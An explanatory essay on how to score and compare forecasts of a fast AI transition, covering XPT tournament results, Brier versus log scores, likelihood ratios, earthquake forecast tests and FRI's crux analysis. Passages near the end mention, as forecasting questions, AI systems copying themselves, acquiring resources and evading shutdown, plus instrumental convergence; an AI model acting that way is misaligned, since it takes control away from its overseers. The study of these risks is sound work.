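The specialists' advantage depended on how a few events turned out. Tetlock and his co-authors recalculated the results for alternative histories. They found that the specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before then.

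An invented example shows how much one country can affect a comparison of forecasters. Suppose a specialist gives it a 40% chance of building a bomb within 25 years, and a generalist gives it 15%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.16 and 0.02 if it doesn't build one in that time, and 0.36 and 0.72 if it does. Nearly every other country will stay without a bomb, as both forecasters expected, so this one case could decide which of them has the better record. The problem is worse when comparing forecasts of a fast transition, because there is only one such case and the subject was not chosen because it changes slowly.

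### The first results from the XPT

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of them concerned the abilities of AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The other three were tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). Participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

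| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result alone is weak evidence about calibration. An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 times, so one in a set of 38 questions would not be surprising. It is more troubling that all four results were better than forecasters expected. If the four had been independent and each had a 9.7% chance, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 11,000.

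They were plainly not independent, because rapid improvement in language models would make all of them more likely. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 had given a 10% chance to very rapid improvement, in which case each result had a 70% chance, and otherwise each had a 3% chance. This forecaster would also have given every result a probability of

$$0.1\times0.70+0.9\times0.03=9.7\%.$$

But their chance of seeing all four would have been $0.1\times0.70^4$, or 2.4% (about 1 in 42), plus a negligible amount from the slower case. The first result would have raised their probability of very rapid improvement from 10% to 72%, and their probability of the next result from 9.7% to 51%. The third and fourth results would hardly have surprised them.

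The four results are therefore much closer to one surprise than to four. They still matter for forecasts of a fast transition, mainly as evidence about AI. The forecaster in the example may have been reasonable to say 10% in 2022. After seeing the results, they should be nearly certain that language models are improving very rapidly, and should raise their probability of a fast transition if that probability depended on how quickly the models improve.

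Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

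In the XPT, both groups underestimated progress in software and overestimated progress in two industries that have to build expensive equipment, so the results don't show that forecasters generally underestimate new technology. A fast transition measured by economic output would need a great deal of new equipment as well as capable AI, so forecasts of its probability could err in either direction. If the transition is defined only by what AI can do, the AI questions are more relevant, and the errors on those were all underestimates.

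According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were nearly equally accurate over the 38 questions. But superforecasters expected less progress than experts in every example above, which made them less accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow. With so few subjects, forecasters who generally doubt new technology can look skilled or unskilled depending on which technologies the tournament includes.

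The experts' forecasts may deserve more weight on AI. They were more accurate on all four AI results, and in Tetlock's study accuracy held up better at long range on subjects where specialists already had a short-range advantage. But Tetlock's finding comes from questions about nuclear weapons and borders, and the four AI results were nearly a single surprise.

### Simple rules and the link to long-term views

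FRI also compared the participants with two rules that require no judgment: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Individual participants in both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin, but they did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median forecast was slightly better than predicting no change, and it was no better than extending the trend.

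The rules did well partly because many of the questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change gets a perfect score on such questions until one of the events happens. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance and exactly one occurs, a forecaster who said 0% every time has an average Brier score of 0.0100, and one who correctly said 1% has 0.0099. The forecaster who ignored the risk does almost as well, and would have done better over a shorter record in which none of the events occurred.

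For this reason, the success of the no-change rule doesn't justify putting the chance of a fast transition near zero. The success of extending trends is harder to apply because the forecast depends on which trend is extended. There is no transition if America's steady 2% growth continues, but if the length of task that AI can complete keeps growing on trend, AI will be able to do most coding within a few years. A forecaster still has to judge which trend will matter more, and results from 38 short-range questions can't determine that.

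If people who were accurate in the short run agreed about the long run, we could give their long-run views more weight. To test this, FRI compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All of the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

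A real connection might be hard to see in these data. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill, and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as only 0.2. Scores based on 38 questions, several of which depended on the same development, contain a lot of luck. Even so, the XPT results so far give no reason to dismiss a high or a low forecast of a fast transition on the grounds that its supporters are bad forecasters.

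More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One that is close to a fast transition is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the result will barely distinguish between the groups, since superforecasters gave that outcome 99% and experts 91%.

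## How much evidence separates 1% from 0.1%

The imbalance between a "yes" and a "no" on the Bostrom question arises whenever two forecasters disagree about an unlikely event, and it grows as their probabilities shrink.

Suppose Maria gives a fast transition a 1% chance of happening in the next year, and Tom gives it 0.1%. When the year is over, we can compare them by dividing the probability that one of them gave to the actual outcome by the probability that the other gave. The result is the likelihood ratio. If the transition happens, the ratio in Maria's favour is

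$$\frac{0.01}{0.001}=10.$$

If it doesn't happen, the ratio in Tom's favour is only

$$\frac{0.999}{0.99}\approx1.009.$$

We multiply our earlier odds on the two forecasters by this ratio to get our new odds. Someone who began with even odds would be 91% sure of Maria's number after a transition, and 50.2% sure of Tom's after a year without one.

The ratios for successive years multiply too, because each number is a hazard rate, the chance of a transition in a given year if none has happened yet. Ten quiet years give Tom a factor of $1.009^{10}$, or about 1.09, which would raise even odds to 52%. He would need 332 quiet years to reach 20 to 1. If Maria had said 10% a year and Tom 1%, the same ten years would give him a factor of about 2.6, and he would reach 20 to 1 in 32 years. A decade without a transition is real evidence against a hazard of 10% a year, but hardly any against 1%. If the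 1% and 0.1% are chances for the whole decade, a quiet decade gives Tom a factor of only 1.009.

The same arithmetic applies to Davidson's prior for AGI. With a first-trial probability of $1/k$ and his preferred single virtual success, the chance of 70 failures in a row is $(k-1)/(k+69)$. This is 1.4% under Laplace's rule, 59% for a first-trial probability of 1/100, and 93% for 1/1,000. Seventy years without AGI since the Dartmouth workshop therefore favour 1/1,000 over Laplace's rule by a factor of 66, but over 1/100 by a factor of only 1.6.

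### How many questions it takes

Comparing Maria and Tom on many rare events would produce more evidence. Imagine a series of questions about unrelated events, to each of which Maria gives 1% and Tom 0.1%. Because likelihood ratios multiply, their logarithms add, and we can work out how much an average question contributes. If Maria is right, the average gain in her favour is

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.001}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999}\approx0.0141.$$

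If Tom is right, the average gain in his favour is

$$0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.99}+0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.01}\approx0.0067.$$

A ratio of 20 to 1 turns even odds into 95%, and its logarithm is about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by the average gain per question gives about 213 questions to reach an expected 20 to 1 if Maria is right, and about 445 if Tom is. It takes more questions if Tom is right because nearly all the evidence for his view comes from events that don't happen, and each of those multiplies the odds in his favor by only 1.009.

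| The two forecasts | Questions to reach 20 to 1 if the higher is right | Questions to reach 20 to 1 if the lower is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 147 | 149 |
| 10% and 1% | 21 | 42 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 213 | 445 |
| 0.1% and 0.01% | 2,135 | 4,470 |

In the three rows where the forecasts differ tenfold, the number of questions grows about tenfold each time the probabilities fall tenfold. Each of these rows has just enough questions to expect about two events if the higher forecast is right, and small probabilities are difficult to test because those events take longer to happen.

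The averages also hide a lot of luck. This is what could happen over 213 questions if Maria is right:

| Events that happen | Chance | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 6.9 to 1 for Tom |
| One | 25% | 1.5 to 1 for Maria |
| Two | 27% | 15 to 1 for Maria |
| Three or more | 36% | At least 149 to 1 for Maria |

If Maria's number is correct, she still has only a 36% chance of being ahead by 20 to 1 after 213 questions, and a 12% chance of being well behind. With 800 questions, her chance of leading by 20 to 1 rises to 90%. If Tom's number is correct, he has a 72% chance of getting through 332 questions without a single event, which would put him ahead by 20 to 1.

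Even if all 172 XPT questions had been about separate events to which Maria gave 1% and Tom 0.1%, the expected likelihood ratio would have been about 11 to 1 in her favor if she was right, and about 3 to 1 in his favor if he was.

### Why one transition is one trial

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Questions about a fast transition rarely are, and the four AI results in the XPT weren't. Suppose Maria and Tom forecast ten signs of the same transition, such as record growth in output, electricity use and company profits. Maria gives each sign 1%, Tom gives each 0.1%, and all ten appear. If the signs were independent, multiplying ten factors of 10 would put Maria ahead by ten billion to one.

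But suppose both of them believed all along that if any one sign appeared, the others would almost certainly follow. The first sign gives Maria a factor of 10. After seeing it, she and Tom both give the second about 95%, so its appearance doesn't favour either of them, and neither do the other eight. Her lead stays at 10 to 1. To calculate the ratio correctly, we need the probability that each forecaster would give to each outcome after learning the earlier ones:

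$$\frac{P_M(x_1)}{P_T(x_1)}\times\frac{P_M(x_2\mid x_1)}{P_T(x_2\mid x_1)}\times\cdots$$

A tournament that collects only a separate probability for each question doesn't have these numbers, so whoever scores it has to guess how far the questions overlap. That guess can matter more than the choice of scoring rule.

Evidence from outcomes that don't happen overlaps in the same way. Suppose one cause, such as a chip shortage, would prevent all ten signs. After nine fail to appear, both forecasters are more confident that the tenth won't appear either, so its absence favors Tom's forecast by a factor of even less than 1.009.

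There is only one world economy, so a given window contains at most one trial of whether it goes through a fast transition, no matter how many people are asked or in how many ways. The 213 independent questions would have to be about other things, like earthquakes and coups. The results would show whether Maria or Tom is better with small probabilities in general, but Tom could forecast earthquakes very well and still be wrong about AI. Nearer questions about AI can help if their answers ought to change what he and Maria believe about the transition.

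### The Brier and log scores near zero

Most tournaments report scores instead of likelihood ratios. A forecast that differs from the true probability raises the expected Brier loss by the square of the difference. Forecasting 1% when the true probability is 0.1% therefore adds only 0.000081, while forecasting 40% when it is 50% adds 0.01, as much as making the first error on about 123 questions.

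Forecasting 40% when the right probability is 50% lowers the expected log score by 0.0204. Forecasting 1% when the right probability is 0.1% lowers it by 0.0067, so three such mistakes reduce the score about as much as the one at 50%. These losses equal the average gains in the sample-size calculation because, if the questions are independent, the difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them. The log score is therefore much better suited to a tournament that mixes rare events with ordinary ones.

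The two scores also differ in how they treat overestimates and underestimates. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) shows that the expected Brier loss is the same whether a forecast is too high or too low by a given amount, while the log score penalizes overconfidence in the likely outcome more than underconfidence. If the true chance is 1%, forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9% have the same expected Brier loss. Under the log score, forecasting 0.1% instead of 1% raises the expected loss by 0.0141, more than five times the 0.0026 increase from forecasting 1.9%.

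Two proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% does better on average than a forecast of 2% under the Brier score, but worse under the log score. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) points out that all strictly proper scores give the true distribution the best expected score, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently. No forecast of a fast transition is likely to be exactly right, so the choice of score can decide which forecaster ranks higher.

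The drawback of the log score is that the loss from a forecast near zero has no limit:

| Forecast for an event that happens | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.9 |
| One in a million | 0.999998 | −13.8 |
| 0% | 1 | −∞ |

This is fair as a measure of evidence. If an event happens, it contradicts a serious forecast of one in a million far more strongly than one of one in a thousand, yet the two forecasts get almost the same Brier score. But some people type 0% because the form accepts only whole percentages, or because they are in a hurry, and one such answer can outweigh years of good forecasts. A tournament can prevent this by setting a minimum of, say, 0.01%, but then its scores can't distinguish between forecasters whose real beliefs are below that minimum.

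### Ten thousand places for an earthquake

Earthquake forecasters can test small probabilities in many places at once. They divide a map into small squares, or "bins", and forecast the chance of at least one strong earthquake in each bin over a given period. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) examines how well different scores can tell two such forecasts apart.

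The simplest case has 10,000 independent bins, each with the same chance of an earthquake. One forecast gives every bin a 0.1% chance, and the other gives every bin a third of that, about 0.033%. The 0.1% figure was chosen because it is similar to an estimate of the chance of a large earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before one struck there. The test calculates a confidence interval for the difference between the two forecasts' average scores, and it counts as choosing a forecast only if the whole interval is on one side of zero.

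| True chance in each bin | Score | Chooses the right forecast | Chooses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Brier | 20.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.1% | Log | 30.3% | 69.6% |
| 0.033% | Brier | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| 0.033% | Log | 15.5% | 84.5% |

Either score leads to the wrong forecast less than 0.1% of the time, but even with 10,000 bins the result is usually inconclusive because few earthquakes happen. On average there are ten if the true chance per bin is 0.1% and about three if it is 0.033%. Choosing the higher forecast requires more than 12 earthquakes under the Brier score and more than 11 under the log score, so a typical result of ten is not enough for either. Choosing the lower forecast requires fewer than two under both scores.

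The likelihood ratio for the same data looks much more decisive than the confidence interval. Ten earthquakes in 10,000 bins are about 75 times as probable if the chance is 0.1% as if it is 0.033%. The two results are consistent because the likelihood ratio compares only those two chances, while the confidence interval allows for any true chance. With ten earthquakes, the true chance could plausibly be 0.05%, which is closer to the lower forecast.

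The figure of 213 questions above assumes that either Maria or Tom is exactly right. If the true probability might be 0.4%, it takes more questions to tell which of them is closer.

Suppose we apply the earthquake test to Maria and Tom with 2,000 independent questions. If Maria is right, she gets the better log score about 90% of the time and the better Brier score 62% of the time. If Tom is right, he gets the better log score 68% of the time and the better Brier score 95% of the time. Neither score extracts more information here, since each depends only on how many of the 2,000 events happen. The difference is that the two forecasters tie under the Brier score if 0.55% of the events happen, halfway between their forecasts, and under the log score if 0.39% do. Serafini and his co-authors found the same pattern with 20,000 bins. The log score's advantage in a mixed tournament comes instead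 from giving rare events more weight relative to ordinary ones.

A badly chosen score can favor the wrong forecast, which is worse than failing to decide between forecasts. Some earthquake researchers have used a "gambling score", in which forecasters win or lose according to how much more or less probability they gave the outcome than the average forecast in the game. In one version, the researchers compared each forecast separately with a reference forecast, which they set at 0.5%. When the true chance was 0.1%, this score favored the forecast of 0.033% a third of the time and almost never favored the correct one. Nearly every bin has no earthquake, and in each of those bins the lower forecast gains slightly more against the reference. The gambling score is not proper when used this way, so it can reward forecasters for reporting a small probability as even lower than they believe it is.

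Serafini and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, using a real five-year forecast for Italy with 8,993 bins whose probabilities varied from place to place. They treated this forecast as the truth and compared it with copies in which every probability was multiplied or divided by the same factor. On average, a forecast a thousand times too low did better than one four times too high under the Brier score, but worse under the log score. They suggest that the log score may be the right choice when overconfidence could put lives at risk, although a few observations can have too much influence on scores of this kind.

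Real earthquakes cluster in space and time, so 8,993 bins contain less evidence than 8,993 independent trials would. Even so, seismologists can issue a new forecast for thousands of places every few years. They can also calculate beforehand whether the data they expect could distinguish two forecasts, a check that Serafini and colleagues recommend for any new score. The same check on Maria's and Tom's forecasts shows that one quiet year can't distinguish them.

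### Forecasts of a growth rate or a date

Many forecasters give a whole distribution, such as for next year's growth or the date AGI arrives. The far ends, or tails, of a distribution are harder to score than a small probability. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish a distribution with the right tail from one with a wrong tail. Two distributions can have almost equal expected scores however much their tails differ.

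Suppose, for example, that annual world growth really follows a bell curve with an average of 3% and a standard deviation of 2%. Growth of 15% or more is then at least six standard deviations above average and has a chance of about one in a billion. One forecaster reports this curve. Another reports a mixture that gives 99.99% of the weight to the same curve and 0.01% to a second curve, under which growth of 15% or more has a 50% chance. The second forecaster's probability of such growth is about one in 20,000, which is about 50,000 times too high.

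But the mixture gives every possible growth rate at least 99.99% of the probability density that the true curve gives it. The second forecaster's average loss under the log score is therefore at most $-\ln(0.9999)$, or about 0.0001 a year, so it would take at least 30,000 years of growth figures for the expected evidence against that forecaster to reach 20 to 1.

Brehmer and Strokorb's proof uses the same kind of mixture. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the second curve, then under any proper scoring rule

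$$\text{expected loss}\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,C,$$

where $C$ is the amount a forecaster would expect to lose by reporting the true curve if the second curve were the truth instead. $C$ doesn't depend on $\lambda$, so shrinking the weight makes the loss as small as you like. But if the second curve has a heavier tail, meaning that its probabilities fall more slowly at the extremes, it will dominate the mixture far enough out, however little weight it has. The forecast then has the wrong kind of tail and an almost perfect expected score.

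This problem doesn't arise for a single yes-or-no event. If we forecast a 1% chance that output will grow by 15% next year when the chance should be 0.1%, the expected loss is fixed at 0.0067 under the log score, and enough independent repetitions would reveal the error. For a growth curve, however many years of data we have, the tail could be badly wrong without the data revealing it.

Anyone interested in a fast transition should therefore ask for the probability of crossing a threshold within a window, such as growth above 15% before 2030, as well as for a full distribution. That probability is still nearly impossible to check against one transition, but at least the score depends on it directly. For dates, the theorem concerns the distant end of the distribution, such as how quickly the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived falls after 2200. We can still score the chance of arrival by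 2030 as an ordinary yes-or-no question.

Giving extra weight to extreme outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. The weighted scores are also proper, so the proof covers them. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that using several scoring rules together doesn't help either. They propose checking extreme forecasts for calibration instead, in two steps. First, they compare how often outcomes exceed a high threshold with how often the forecasts implied they would. Then, for the outcomes above the threshold, they check whether the amounts by which they exceed it match the forecasts.

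Both steps are necessary. A forecaster who gives every extreme outcome ten times too much probability can still be right about how large the extremes are when they occur. Another may be right on average about how often extremes occur but badly underestimate their size.

Allen and colleagues demonstrate the method on forecasts of rainfall in Europe, where heavy rain is common enough to give them many cases. For world output, we have only one growth figure a year, and none in modern records is above 15%. We could do the first check only weakly, by noting that forecasters who expected no such growth have been right so far, and we couldn't do the second at all.

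### What the Bostrom question can settle

The Bostrom question asks for a yes or no by a fixed date, so we can work out the possible likelihood ratios in advance. This table adds the forecasts for later dates in Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* to the 2030 figures from the Forecasting Research Institute:

| Bostrom affirms AGI by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Factor for the experts if "yes" | Factor for the superforecasters if "no" |
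|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 9% | 9 | 1.09 |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Someone who now thinks the experts and the superforecasters are equally likely to be right would be 90% confident in the experts after a "yes" in 2030, and 52% confident in the superforecasters after a "no". Reaching an expected 20 to 1 would take about 25 independent questions like this one if 9% is right, and about 49 if 1% is right. There is only one Bostrom question, and its two later dates don't count as independent questions, because a "yes" by 2030 is also a "yes" by 2050, and the factor of 1.5 for a "no" by 2050 already includes the factor of 1.09 for a "no" by 2030.

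A "no" by 2050 is stronger evidence than a "no" by 2030 because the experts gave "yes" a substantial chance by 2050. Waiting also makes a "yes" less informative because both groups considered it fairly likely in the long run.

The 9% is the median of only five people's forecasts, which makes it less reliable. The median was 3% among all the XPT experts who answered, a group of 12 to 15 people that included specialists in nuclear and biological risk. Using that median, a "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of 3, and a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of 1.02. The spread of the AI experts' forecasts on this question also roughly tripled during the tournament, while the superforecasters' spread fell by about two-fifths. A "yes" would therefore support the particular experts who gave it a high probability much more than it would support AI experts in general.

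Another of Hadshar's comparisons shows how much a result can depend on five people. On the XPT question about 15% growth by 2100, the five AI experts who also answered a later survey had a median of 25%, compared with 2.75% for the superforecasters. When the later survey asked the same question, the median was 5% for its 23 AI experts and 3% for the superforecasters. If the growth happened, the first pair of medians would favor the experts by a factor of about 9, and the second by a factor of less than 2. The later survey offered no reward for accuracy and didn't let people work in teams, so its answers may be less careful, but they come from far more experts.

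Bostrom could also say that AGI exists without a fast transition having happened. In the later survey, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 when the definition required cheap AI to replace human labour fully or to transform the economy as deeply. In the XPT, they had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. Unless their answers are inconsistent, they think he might apply the term to something much less powerful. If he does so by 2030, the factor of 9 will apply to forecasts of what he would say. How much of it carries over to forecasts of 15% growth depends on how closely each forecaster thinks such growth is connected to his statement.

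## Why forecasters differ by factors of ten or more

The widest gaps in the XPT concerned the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Extinction is one possible consequence of a fast transition, and someone could be sure of the transition while giving extinction almost no chance. But participants forecast extinction for three dates, so their answers show how the size of a disagreement depends on the window:

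| Date | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Ratio for extinction | Ratio for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 9 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 2.2 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 1.2 |

The last column compares the groups' forecasts that Nick Bostrom will affirm by each date that AGI exists.

If both groups had assumed a constant hazard, the experts' probability of extinction would be about 8 times the superforecasters' at every date. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% gives about 0.04% by 2030, and the experts' 3% gives about 0.3%. Both groups gave much lower figures for 2030 because they expect most of the danger to come later. The superforecasters placed a larger share of it after 2030 than the experts did.

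Two forecasters who disagree modestly about dates can give probabilities that differ by a large factor over a short window. Suppose each forecasts a technology's arrival with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of 15 years, one centred on 2050 and the other on 2070. Their probabilities of arrival by 2100 are nearly equal, at 99.96% and 98%. By 2050 they are 50% and 9%, a ratio of 5.5, and by 2030 they are 9.1% and 0.4%, a ratio of 24. A short window covers only the early tail of each curve, and the tails shrink at different rates.

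The forecasts for AGI follow this pattern. Dividing the ratio for extinction by the ratio for AGI leaves about 22 for 2030, 16 for 2050 and 7 for 2100. Disagreement about when AGI will arrive may therefore explain part of the gap, especially for 2030, but a large disagreement about what happens afterwards remains. The calculation is rough because it divides medians and the ratio for AGI comes from five experts.

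Estimates within each group differ far more than the groups' medians do. The highest superforecaster estimate of extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. All but two of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between about one in a thousand and near certainty. For 2030, the experts' answers covered about ten orders of magnitude. Some forecasters who gave the lowest answers may have meant only "practically impossible". But the answers vary so much that "the experts' view" is a poor description of the 3% median.

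### What debate changed

The XPT gave participants time and money to persuade one another, but hardly any of them succeeded. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI's near future while still disagreeing about extinction. For example, their median dates for an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad were 2030 for the experts and 2035 for the superforecasters.

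Critics offered several explanations for why the forecasters had not persuaded one another. Discussion within teams had faded over the summer, and one participant encountered nobody with deep knowledge of machine learning. Scott Alexander doubted that even a smart person could absorb the case for AI risk in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions.

In April and May 2023, FRI tested these explanations with an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had argued their case well. It also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, AI safety researchers and generalists with a good knowledge of AI, chosen as likely to put the probability of an AI catastrophe above 10%.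 Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested many of the concerned participants. Because FRI selected the groups for their disagreement, the gap between them is larger than it would be between two random samples of forecasters.

For eight weeks, the participants read, argued on a forum and held video calls in pairs, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

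| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, and the ratio between their odds fell from about 330 to about 210, so the two groups were still far apart. Little of this convergence came from the debate. Six of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the growing attention to AI risk among governments and the public after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one increase that only corrected a typing mistake.

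Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they still disagreed. In a survey at the end, members of each group listed the other side's best arguments, and their lists closely matched what the other side had written. People can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength, and some participants complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. But the median sceptic's forecast was 0.12% even after 80 hours of study.

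### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Among AI researchers in general, unfamiliarity with AI safety ideas may matter more. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people who work on or study AI how well they knew some of these ideas. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

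People who knew less about safety research tended to worry less. One idea in that research is "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of those who knew this idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

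The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have a reason to read about its dangers. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and are far more worried than the rest, and they could have produced much of the correlation.

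The sample is also a problem. About a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in AI safety were probably more likely to do so. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study. The survey also measured agreement on a five-point scale rather than asking for probabilities, so it can't explain why one person says 1% and another 0.1%.

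The survey also tested whether learning the arguments changes minds. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short articles: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the data were too weak to show that the articles had an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in FRI's project went through a much stronger one and their median forecast hardly moved.

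### How much a nearer question can change a view

People who understand each other and still disagree about 2100 may agree on which earlier developments would change their minds. FRI asked its participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts, most of which would be resolved by 2030. Participants and staff thought of about 250, and FRI collected forecasts on the most promising.

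A good crux needs a reasonable chance of going either way, and its answer has to matter. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two in a measure called the value of information. Let $u$ be a person's current credence in the distant event, and $c$ their credence that the nearer question will resolve "yes". Let $u_1$ and $u_0$ be what they would believe about the distant event after a "yes" and after a "no". The value of the question is

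$$V=c\,D(u_1,u)+(1-c)\,D(u_0,u),$$

$$D(a,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

Here $D(a,b)$ is the average gain in log score from forecasting $a$ instead of $b$ when $a$ is right. This is the same quantity that determined how many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart.

In one of their examples, Alice gives an AI catastrophe 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her forecast to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The value of the question to her is

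$$0.35\times0.0184+0.65\times0.0061\approx0.0104.$$

The maximum value for her is 0.50, for a question whose answer would show for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The question about AI copying itself has about 2% of that value, which is similar to the best questions FRI found for the concerned group as a whole. When each participant could choose their own best question, the median value was 5% of the maximum for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

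People who give an event a very low probability can't expect to learn much about it from any question that resolves sooner. If someone gives an event 0.1%, they can give at most a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise their credence to 1%, because $10\%\times1\%$ already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Someone who gives a fast transition 0.1% today, but thinks there is a 20% chance they will give it 1% next year, should already be giving it at least 0.2%.

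Some popular subjects had no value as cruxes for the median person in either group, including whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and AI risk, and 4% growth would not have surprised them much. The most valuable question for each group was whether people it trusts will change their minds. The sceptics trust superforecasters, and the concerned group trusts well-known alignment researchers, who study how to make AI reliably pursue what people want.

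### How much a nearer question can narrow a disagreement

A question can change one person's mind without reducing the disagreement between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore use a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is how much a question is expected to reduce a disagreement. They measure the disagreement between forecasts $p$ and $q$ as $D(p,q)+D(q,p)$, the sum of what each person would gain in log score by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right.

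Their strongest crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR, or a group like it, will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. For the typical pair of opponents, under the aliases Blake and Yael, the forecasts of catastrophe were:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points | Disagreement by log score |
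|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.13 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.60 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.92 |

Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds (the square root of the product) gives a compromise of 22%. With this weight on the middle row, the expected disagreement by log score falls about 5%, from 1.13 to 1.07. The expected gap in percentage points falls from 22.7 to 21.7.

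If evaluators find the abilities, Blake and Yael will be further apart than they are now. The gap is expected to narrow because evaluators may find nothing, which would make Yael less worried. This expectation depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely the finding is. Yael can't expect their own forecast to change on average, since a 31.5% chance of it rising to 30.5% and a 68.5% chance of it falling to 19.4% average to the present 22.9%. Under the compromise estimate, evaluators are more likely to find nothing than Yael thinks. If Blake and Yael had both given the finding 22%, and their current forecasts were consistent with that, the expected gap in percentage points wouldn't have changed.

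An ideal crux is a question whose answer people predict differently, but which would lead them to similar forecasts once they knew the answer. Suppose Alice puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it doesn't. Alice gives that transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know whether it has happened, they will agree almost completely. The best questions FRI found each removed only about 5% of the typical pair's disagreement.

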